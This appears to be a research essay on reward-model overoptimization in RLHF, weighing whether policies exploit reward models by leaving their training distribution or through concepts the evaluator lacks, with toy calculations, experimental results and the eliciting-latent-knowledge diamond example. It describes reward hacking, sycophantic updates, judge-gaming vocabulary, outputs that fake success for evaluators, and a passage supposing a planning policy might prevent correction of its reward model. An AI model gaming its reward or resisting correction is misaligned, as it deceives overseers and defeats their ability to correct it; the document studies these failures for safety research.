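# Do policies exploit reward models through a gap in concepts or only by leaving the training distribution?

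## How reward models are trained and how optimizing against them fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly with language models, where nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three linked processes: people judge sample outputs, a network called the reward model learns to give scores that match those judgements, and the system being trained, called the policy, learns to produce outputs that score well.

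A reward model's score only approximates human judgement, and a policy that trains against it hard enough produces outputs that get worse as their scores keep rising. Researchers disagree about why. The policy may have moved to outputs that the reward model never learned to score, or it may have learned to track distinctions for which the reward model, or the people whose judgements it was trained on, have no concept.

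### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A labeller, usually a person but sometimes another model, picks the better response in each pair. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes the colour to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The labeller picks A. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that choosing between responses is often easier and more reliable than giving each an absolute score. Labellers still disagree, though, and a response can win just by being longer or more confident.

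The reward model is usually a language model with one extra output, a single number for the whole response. To connect numbers to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeller picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeller picked A. An update that widens the difference to 2 raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. If the labeller had picked B, the loss at the original scores would have been 1.31, and training would have raised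 B's score and lowered A's.

Adding ten to every score does not change the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset. The network still scores responses unlike any in those pairs, but those scores have not been checked against labels and depend on how the network happens to generalize.

### Optimizing a policy against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, and a larger n optimizes more strongly for the reward model's score.

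In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many updates, the policy's responses can become very different from those it wrote at the start of training.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far optimization has moved a policy from its starting point. It is the average, over the optimized policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's current and original probability, measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and one that always gives a response it used to give one time in fifty has a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. For best-of-n sampling, a simpler formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats as an upper bound. It gives 0.6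 nats for n = 4, 4.5 for n = 256 and 8.0 for n = 8,192, so the distance grows much more slowly than n.

In reinforcement learning, developers often keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this penalty a last-resort hedge because it limits how far a faulty score can move the policy but doesn't correct the score. Some recent large-scale training runs drop the penalty.

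KL divergence measures a policy's distance from the starting policy, which is not quite the same as its distance from the reward model's training data. The two distances roughly agree when the starting policy generated the labelled responses, but can differ otherwise.

### The typical curve

The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the standard it should track. In principle the gold reward is human judgement, but most experiments use a larger reward model instead because asking people about every output costs too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced this substitute and measured both rewards as the KL divergence grew.

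As optimization continues, the proxy reward keeps rising. The gold reward rises with it at first, then flattens and falls. Overoptimization is the stage where the gold reward falls while the proxy reward still rises.

A toy case adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how gold reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimized against a proxy. The policy can give only three responses to a prompt, and it starts by giving the first and second 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their gold rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% gold reward and 40% some irrelevant quality. Suppose the first two responses have none of that quality and the third has the full amount. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so a check on ordinary outputs would find little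 wrong with it.

The policy maximizes proxy reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the starting policy, so a smaller λ means harder optimization. The optimal policy gives each response its starting probability times exp(proxy reward / λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

| Optimization | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
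| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate optimization mostly swaps the mediocre second response for the good first one. Hard optimization gives the bad third response 86% of the time.

The location of the peak depends partly on how many labels the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward can grow no faster than roughly the smaller of √K and √(log M). Increasing K past about log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

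They then had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels, and ran best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. With noiseless labels, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons (R² of 0.97 to 0.99). That quantity rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The theory leaves out generalization from compared responses to new ones, which is the point in dispute here, so the result helps more to locate the peak than to explain why the scores go wrong beyond it.

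### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A model overfits when it memorizes its training examples, so its results on them improve while its results on held-out examples of the same task get worse. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overoptimization. An overoptimized policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but earning more proxy reward no longer means doing better at what people wanted.

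In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert concludes that overoptimization is a measurement problem and not a generalization problem. That is right about the policy but less clearly right about the reward model, which may rank its labelled pairs well and then score the policy's later outputs wrongly. In that case, the reward model has failed to generalize. Gao and colleagues in fact treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

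An Anthropic experiment described by Lambert shows that part of the failure comes from the reward model itself. Researchers split preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and scored its outputs with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. The comparison would not have detected errors common to both models, such as a taste the labellers shared, because those would have raised both scores.

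### A goal defined in an outdated picture of the world

The idea that a goal can fail because of the concepts behind it is older than RLHF for language models. In this literature, an ontology is the set of variables and categories a system uses to represent the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asked what happens to a goal defined in an agent's ontology when the agent replaces that ontology with a better one. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a set temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a similar failure, in which the specification of a goal matches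 no structure in the model the agent has learned.

When the old ontology assigns a value to each of its states, De Blanc's remedy is to map new states to old ones and give each new state the value of the state it maps to. The map is chosen so that the two models predict each other's behaviour as closely as possible. In the worked example, an agent wants to be at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that it has five. A simple search finds a map that sends each end to the matching end and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

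This kind of translation gives two new states the same value whenever they map to the same old state, however they differ. This does no harm in the corridor example, because the goal was about one end of the corridor and both models represent the ends. If the goal had depended on a difference that only the new model represents, the translation would have erased that difference.

In RLHF, the old and new ontologies can be in separate networks, because the reward model's categories stay fixed after its training ends while the policy keeps learning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how the policy's output distribution drifts during training, and how a reward model that does not adapt loses its alignment with the goal. The policy may also come to represent distinctions that the reward model lacks. This gap would be harder to notice than a crisis in de Blanc's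 sense, which leaves the agent unable to evaluate its options until it resolves the crisis. A reward model returns a score for any text, even when it lacks a relevant category.

### Three parties and three gaps

RLHF involves human labellers, a reward model and a policy, and any two of them can represent the same output differently. "Evaluator" can mean either the reward model or the labellers, so the claim that a policy exploits a mismatch with its evaluator is ambiguous unless we specify which one.

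A gap can exist between the labellers and the reward model, for example when the labellers can tell a correct answer from a merely confident one but the reward model has learned to score tone. Another can exist between the reward model and the policy, when the policy finds something that earns reward for reasons no person would endorse. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks left over from reward-model training. Anyone reading that output would see the fault at once, so the labellers' concepts are not the cause.

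Even a reward model that copied the labellers' judgement perfectly would not close the gap between the labellers and the policy. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained on feedback from people who watched flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself in the line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, and the labellers could not tell the difference. Experiments with a gold reward model leave such cases out, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their setup.

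The robotic hand is a case of missing information. The labellers knew what grasping is, and a second camera would have shown them whether the hand was doing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this situation, with some variables that the evaluator can observe and others that stay hidden. Every variable in this setup has a name, so the evaluator can at least ask about the hidden ones. An evaluator that lacks a concept can't even ask the question. For example, a reward model might detect whether an answer cites a source but have no concept of whether the source supports the claim. It would then give the same score to a citation that supports the claim and one that doesn't, even with the full text of the source as input.

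### Two accounts and a third possible cause

The distributional account holds that a reward model is reliable only near the outputs labeled for its training, and that optimization moves the policy outside this distribution. The reward model scores some outputs there too high, and the policy learns to produce them.

According to the ontological account, the policy's concepts capture distinctions that matter to the goal but that the evaluator's concepts cannot express. The evaluator therefore gives the same score to outputs that differ in these ways, so optimization can make the outputs worse without lowering the reward.

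A reward model can also misjudge outputs similar to those it was trained on. If labellers tend to prefer long or flattering answers, it will learn to reward length and flattery, and a policy can exploit that without leaving the training distribution or using a concept the reward model lacks. Neither account covers this kind of error, which may explain some well-known failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Training had included a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and according to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's review, that signal overpowered the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests, and users in trials preferred it to the previous version.

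Any of the three causes could produce a curve that rises and then falls. In the toy case above, the third response might score too high because no label covered it, because the reward model has no category for what is wrong with it, or because labellers liked the irrelevant quality.

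## The case that the policy has only left the reward model's training distribution

The distributional account relies on only two facts, neither specific to language models. A reward model has no labels to correct its scores for responses unlike those it was trained on, and optimization favours responses whose scores are too high. These facts would explain the exploitation even if the policy had no concept that the reward model lacks.

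Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this problem the reward-model generalization gap. A reward model may predict preferences well among responses from the policy that supplied the comparisons, but badly among the optimized policy's responses. In most machine-learning systems, unfamiliar data appear for reasons unrelated to the model's outputs, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In RLHF, the unfamiliar data depend on the reward model's scores, because optimization makes high-scoring responses more common. Scoring a good response too low loses a chance to improve the policy, but scoring a bad one too high leads the policy to produce it.

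### A worked example with length

Suppose the quality of an answer is L − L²/8, where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 400 words and falls after that. Labellers have compared only answers of up to 200 words, and they always pick the better one. In that range the longer answer is always better, so a reward model with the score r = L ranks every labelled pair correctly. It would also pass any test on new pairs from the same range.

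| Length in words | Covered by labels? | Score (r = L) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 1 | 0.875 |
| 200 | Yes | 2 | 1.5 |
| 400 | No | 4 | 2 |
| 600 | No | 6 | 1.5 |
| 800 | No | 8 | 0 |

At 800 words, the score is 8 but the answer is no better than a blank page. The best answer, at 400 words, is also outside the labelled range, so the policy had to leave that range to find it. A policy can therefore go off-distribution without overoptimizing. Limiting the policy to 200 words would prevent the collapse but sacrifice a quarter of the achievable quality.

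This reward model has the only concept it needs, since only length matters and the model measures it perfectly. Its mistake is in how it relates length to reward, over a range of lengths where no label could have corrected it. A few comparisons between 400-word and 800-word answers would expose the mistake.

Noisier labels would help a little here. If labellers chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a 100-word answer would beat a blank one 71% of the time, but a 200-word answer would beat a 100-word one only 65% of the time. The drop shows that the benefit of extra length is shrinking. A reward model that assumed a quadratic curve could then recover the peak at 400 words, but the data give no reason to prefer a quadratic to a curve that levels off.

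In a similar example from Zhao, labellers prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out qualifications, and the reward model learns to reward length. The important difference is that length here only stands in for completeness, so padding a 100-word answer to 150 words could raise its score without improving it, which would be an in-distribution error. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones, but we would expect this under both explanations, so it doesn't favour either.

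### Why optimization finds rare errors

A reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up under optimization. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every response correctly except one worthless response, which it scores as 1. The starting policy writes that response once in 10,000 tries. The root-mean-square error over the policy's outputs is only 0.01, and a person checking a few hundred outputs would probably never see the bad response. Best-of-n sampling with n = 10,000 draws it at least once 63% of the time, and returns it in all of those cases if nothing else scores as high.

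Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, formalize this as a theorem. They let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses and bound the regret, which is how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy in true reward. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as ε√n, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly misjudged one. In the example above, ε√n is 0.01 × 100, or 1, which is the whole range of the reward. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows at about this rate, so the growth is not just an artifact of a loose bound.

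The same theory suggests an alternative to best-of-n, with a penalty that grows steeply as the selection rule makes a response more common than it was under the starting policy. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n but did not fall under the alternative. We would expect this result if the distributional account were right, because the alternative penalises reliance on high scores for rare responses. But it would work just as well if the reward model had misjudged those responses because it lacked a concept, since the guarantee doesn't depend on what caused the errors.

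For reinforcement learning, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A low enough expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with high regret. They identify the shift in distribution during optimization as the main source of the high regret. *CriticHack* (2026) shows how severe hidden errors can be in robotics. On a drawer task, one published success detector reported success on a larger share of attempts with the wrong object than of real successes.

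### Failure with a perfect reward signal

One argument for the account starts by assuming away most other problems. Suppose developers have a perfect reward signal that is impractical to use on every output, perhaps because it takes careful human deliberation. They use it to train a reward model, and they train the policy at the same time so that they can label its new outputs as it changes. The policy has no hidden aims and only pursues high scores.

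Exploitation is still likely, because the space of possible outputs is vast and the labels cover very little of it. A single region with inflated scores, anywhere in that space, is enough to make the highest-scoring output a bad one. Similarly, when researchers searched for the image that an early image classifier rated most dog-like, they found one that resembled a Dalmatian but was not a picture of a dog.

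Training the policy and reward model together works when the policy discovers exploits by trial and error, because people can label each exploit and improve the reward model. But a policy that can plan might work out which actions would score highly without having tried them, and its first attempt could do serious damage before anyone had labelled anything like it. Such a policy might also have a reason to prevent the correction, since a corrected reward model would steer it away from outcomes that the current one scores highly.

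This problem is less worrying if reward models generalize well. A sufficiently good one might give its highest scores to outputs close to those people really like, even far from its labels, and nothing in the argument suggests this is impossible. Penalizing unfamiliar outputs is another option, but it also rules out good new ones, as the length example showed.

Assuming a perfect signal rules out faults in the labellers' concepts, but it doesn't rule out a gap in concepts between the reward model and the policy. The reward model might still go wrong off-distribution precisely where it has no category for what matters. The argument supports the distributional account by showing that policies could exploit reward models even if the labels were flawless, but it assumes the off-distribution errors without explaining them.

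### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues provided the main empirical support for this account. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, PPO without a KL penalty.

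They found that a simple formula described the gold reward under each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward is:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines the initial rise and β the later fall. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The second formula has an infinite slope at the start, so it can't be right very close to that point.

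Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold reward well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, under both methods. In reinforcement learning α hardly changed with proxy size, so the main benefit of a larger reward model there was a slower decline.

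### Why they blame the decline on unfamiliar outputs

Gao and colleagues interpret the formulas using a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing outputs with high proxy scores then partly means choosing outputs whose noise happens to be high. If the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. This explains why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it can't explain a fall in the gold reward.

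They expect most of the fall, and so most of the β term, to come from the extremal kind. As optimization moves the policy's outputs out of the reward model's training distribution, the relation between proxy and gold rewards weakens, as it does for length in the example above. They give little weight to two other kinds. They expect causal failures, in which the proxy rewards a feature that merely correlates with quality, to look much like noise. They judged their models too weak for adversarial failures, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

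This argument by elimination leaves some alternatives open. The paper's proof about noise covers only normal noise and tightly bounded noise, and the paper acknowledges that other noise distributions might produce a decline. It also doesn't measure how well the labels covered the outputs that the proxy misjudged.

In the same passage, Gao and colleagues say the extremal kind can also be thought of as the proxy "failing to depend on relevant features", which is more awkward for the distributional account. They compare this with earlier theoretical work in which a proxy that ignores some features can lead to unlimited losses. A reward model might ignore a feature because the labels never required it, which fits the distributional account, or because it can't represent the feature at all, which fits the ontological one. The β term therefore doesn't show which account is right.

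### Testing the inference

The best evidence against a deep conceptual gap is that overoptimization appeared even though the gold model, the proxies and the policy all used the GPT-3 architecture. This suggests that overoptimization doesn't require a radically different way of representing the world.

But the smallest proxy had only 3 million parameters, one two-thousandth as many as the gold model. A network that small can probably tell fluent text from broken text but may well be unable to tell a sound argument from a bad one. Larger proxies suffered less from overoptimization, as we would expect under either account. A larger network may extrapolate better from the same labels, or it may draw distinctions that a small one can't.

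A sample from the paper illustrates this ambiguity. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Single prompts are noisy, though, and with n = 30,000 it selected a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The tornado sentence is readable English from the same policy that generated the labelled responses, but it doesn't solve the riddle. One can call it off-distribution in the sense that it is a rare response to that prompt. It seems just as natural to say that a network of that size couldn't tell a solution from a sentence about holes and storms.

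The example also shows that "off-distribution" has a fairly weak meaning in these experiments. Best-of-n can only return responses that the starting policy already writes, so the term can only refer to responses of that kind that the labels covered thinly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses "out of distribution" differently, to describe a test set that differs from the training questions. It reports that a policy trained on medical questions reached a peak gold score of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, so the decline could simply mean that the rubrics left something out.

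Distance can't be the whole explanation. In Gao and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and for the same decline. If a reward model's errors depended only on how far the policy had moved, the two methods would have given the same gold reward at the same distance. Their curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. KL divergence also counts changes that don't affect the score, and a small, targeted change can do a lot of damage.

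Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy can already have large errors near the starting policy. If the policy starts out giving some overrated response 5% of the time, that response would have turned up repeatedly in the labelled data, and raising its frequency to 50% takes only 0.8 nats of KL divergence. But a reward model that scores everything too high by the same amount is harmless, because it still ranks responses correctly. Wahi also describes a production system in which revising a prompt to use vocabulary the judge favoured raised the judge's pass rate for rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, without changing the system's precision at identifying defects.

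Another result, from Gao and colleagues, slightly favors the distributional explanation. They suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. If small networks lacked crucial concepts, extra data shouldn't fully make up for their size. The results supported the hypothesis, but Gao and colleagues considered the evidence weak, and the validation loss might already reflect the missing concepts.

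In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment could at most show that the reward model's own errors are enough to produce the curve.

### A scaling law with no concepts in it

Aouad and colleagues' scaling law seems to provide a stronger argument. It relates the gain in gold reward to the number of comparisons, M, and the KL budget, K, and they derive it from a model in which gold rewards are independent and normally distributed. The model doesn't represent concepts or even similarity between responses.

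M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others. Even a policy that used the data perfectly could therefore do no better than pick the best of 2M random draws. The highest of 2M normal draws exceeds the average by at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. If every response is a candidate for every prompt, this limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. A KL budget of K also limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations, however good the data are, and the lower of the two limits applies.

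In the paper's experiments, the predicted dependence on the number of labels, M, fitted the peak gold reward with an R² of 97 to 99%. In a noisier version, with a third of the labels changed at random, the R² was still about 95 to 96%. So describing how the best achievable gold reward grows with the number of labels doesn't require any mention of concepts. Other things equal, that favours the simpler account, that the policy has only left the reward model's training distribution.

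The law favours the distributional account less than its R² suggests, mainly because it leaves out the decline after the peak, which is the point in dispute. Aouad and colleagues picked the best n for each proxy and fitted the law to the peak of each curve. The decline doesn't occur in their theory either. The proxy in their proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score and never an inflated one. Under that proxy, optimizing harder can stop helping but can't hurt on average. The theory thus omits both the upward errors that the distributional account relies on and the missing concepts that the ontological account relies on.

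A high R² would also be hard to avoid, because each line has two free coefficients, which Aouad and colleagues estimated separately for each proxy size from ten trained models. A proxy that lacked some important concept might gain less from each additional label, but its line would then be flatter, with no loss of R². Straight-line growth in M fitted badly (an R² of 57% for the smallest proxy with clean labels, against 99% for the square root of log M), but this mostly confirms that returns diminish, as almost any theory of learning from labels would predict.

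The law also works when its assumptions fail. Aouad and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts and evaluated on 128 others, so the proxies' success there depended on generalizing from one set to the other. The theory represents this only through a single number for how much the candidate responses to different prompts overlap. It also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but on all four prompts they examined, the scores were skewed towards low values. The law may therefore be more general than its derivation, but if so, its success is weak evidence that reward models behave as the derivation assumes.

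### Same labels, different scores

*Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that labels leave scores undetermined. It reported that reward models with similar results on familiar data could give very different rewards to a policy's outputs. Underspecification means that the training data are compatible with many models that behave alike on those data and differently elsewhere.

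*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were about equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

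The reward models disagreed under optimization. When one was used to pick the best of n responses, the others scored its picks lower than it did, and the difference was much larger for models with a different pretraining seed. Two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse, and it persisted in larger reward models.

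This is very clean evidence for the distributional account. The models in each comparison had the same architecture, labels and source of pretraining text, so none of those can explain why they diverged. The result also suggests that Anthropic's experiment with split preference data, in which gains on one reward model stopped carrying over to the other, may have understated the problem, because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, both of those reward models had the same pretraining data.

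Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, especially when their pretraining differed. On the Reddit task, best-of-n beat the unoptimized policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model and 90% of the time with an average of five separately pretrained ones. But all the models shared some errors. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of responses were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although labellers had preferred longer ones only slightly. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries got shorter and dropped their numbers.

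Eisenstein and colleagues explain these shared errors as shared extrapolation. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples in their training data, but they disagree too little far from it, where they may all continue the same trend. The list format fits this explanation well, because the labels showed no preference for lists. But reward models that all lacked the same concept would agree just as much. So although disagreement between reward models probably means that the labels did not settle a response's score, the models may also agree because they share an error.

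Later work supports the finding and shifts attention to pretraining. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preference data gave different scores to identical responses, even though they shared a partly trained base. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models' scores depend partly on the family of language model they are built on. Those built on Google's Gemma lean towards communion, the psychologists' term for values such as warmth and connection, and those built on Alibaba's Qwen do so more strongly.

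Someone who holds the distributional account can accept that where there are no labels, something else has to determine the reward model's scores. But if that something is what the network learned in pretraining, the way the network represents responses helps determine which errors a policy can exploit, and the account can no longer treat the reward model's concepts as irrelevant.

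## The case that policy and evaluator use different concepts

If the way a network represents responses affects its errors, a policy might exploit an evaluator just because the two use different concepts. The best-developed version of this argument is about a policy and the people who judge it, but it extends to reward models because they learn from those people's judgements.

### Two models of one world

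A person who judges an AI system's work relies on some picture of how the world behaves. We can write that picture as a world-model with four parts, (S, P, Ω, O):

- S is the set of possible histories, each a sequence of events, such as a cup sliding off a table and breaking.
- P is the probability the person gives each history before seeing anything.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
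- O gives the observation that each history would produce.

When the person sees a video, they keep only the histories that would have produced it, weight them by P, and use those weighted histories to answer questions.

The AI has its own world-model, (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Ω is the same because the AI and the evaluator see the same videos, but everything else can differ. The evaluator's S might describe solid objects, while the AI's S′ describes small parts that join and separate. "Tree" might be a basic category in S but have no equivalent in S′, which has different categories for plants.

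To tell a person how many trees are in a garden, the system has to translate. The intended translation is a map c from S′ to S, which takes each history in the system's model to the matching history in the person's. Like de Blanc's map from an agent's new states to its old ones, c translates between models and discards detail. The system uses its own model to work out what is happening, applies c, and answers as a well-informed person would.

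There is also an indirect map, c*, which goes from a history s′ in the system's model to the video that s′ would produce, and from that video to what a person would conclude on seeing it. In symbols, c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)), the person's probability for each history s given that video.

Suppose a guard uses a camera to check on a diamond. Before looking, the guard thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe, a 9% chance that a thief has taken it and left the camera alone, and a 1% chance that a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to keep showing it. If the video shows the diamond, the guard can rule out the 9% case and should think the diamond is safe with probability 0.90/0.91, or about 99%.

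| What happened | Result under c | Result under c* |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Safe | 99% safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked | Stolen, camera hacked | 99% safe |

The indirect map does not distinguish a real success from a faked one that looks the same. A system that searches for plans with good results under c* therefore has no basis for choosing the real success. It may even choose the fake, since a hacked camera can show a perfect safety record that no real vault could match.

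An ordinary reward model can't use c, because its input is the policy's response, which is an observation, and it has no access to the policy's internal state. If it fits the labels perfectly, it reproduces the labellers' judgments of how things look. The choice between c and c* arises only for a system with access to the internal representations of the policy or another network.

### Why the indirect map may be easier to learn

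The map c* fits people's answers better than c does when people make mistakes. When they judge correctly, both maps give the right answer, so training on those answers can't distinguish them. Which map a network learns may therefore depend on which is simpler.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a system that answers through c a direct translator and one that answers through c* a human simulator. A human simulator needs a copy of the human world-model and a way to draw conclusions from it. That copy stays the same size however large the AI system's own model becomes. A direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in the system's terms, and those definitions can get longer as the two models diverge. A system that models solid bodies can count the people in a room fairly directly. One that models physical fields would first have to identify atoms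 among the fields, molecules among the atoms and bodies among the molecules.

There are also reasons to expect training to produce a direct translator instead. A human simulator has to represent how all of a person's concepts relate to one another, while a direct translator only has to locate them. The translator can also reuse conclusions the system has already reached, whereas the simulator has to work out separately what a person would infer. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring the translator by penalizing slow answers, but they found a case where this could fail. In their example, a thief has hacked the camera but has not yet decided whether to steal the diamond. The guard is already certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still unsettled. A network penalized for slow answers could therefore save time by reporting what the guard will believe.

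These arguments compare the complexity of two imagined programs, and nobody has measured that complexity in a trained network. They show that a system could learn c*, but not how often real systems do.

### Exploits that look ordinary

If the distributional account is right, exploited outputs should differ from the labelled ones in some way that the reward model handles badly, whereas on the ontological account they can look familiar and good to the evaluator. The hacked camera shows a diamond on its pedestal, just as it did on every uneventful day in the training data, so a filter for unusual videos would let the footage through.

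An in-distribution error, such as a reward for flattery, can look just as familiar, but in that case the labels are already biased. A small example shows that evaluators can also fail when their labels are unbiased.

Suppose an answer is worth 2 if it cites a source that supports its claim and −2 if it cites one that doesn't. Labellers can't open the source, but they know that 90% of citations in the training data support their claims, so they value a cited answer at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The reward model learns to give cited answers that score.

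| Citations that support the claim | Learned score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 90% (training data) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0 |
| None | 1.6 | −2 |

The score is exactly right on average for the training data, so testing it on held-out labels would reveal no error. But a policy that always cites sources that don't support its claims still scores 1.6, even though its answers are worth −2.

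If citations score the same whether or not they support the claim, the score doesn't train the policy to prefer either kind, so something else must favour the unsupporting ones. Suppose a policy that can cite anything chooses sources with impressive titles, and labellers like these titles enough to add 0.1 to the score. Unsupporting citations then score 1.7 and supporting ones 1.6. The ontological account needs some advantage of this kind to explain overoptimization, because a blind spot alone explains only why the proxy reward doesn't fall when the gold reward does.

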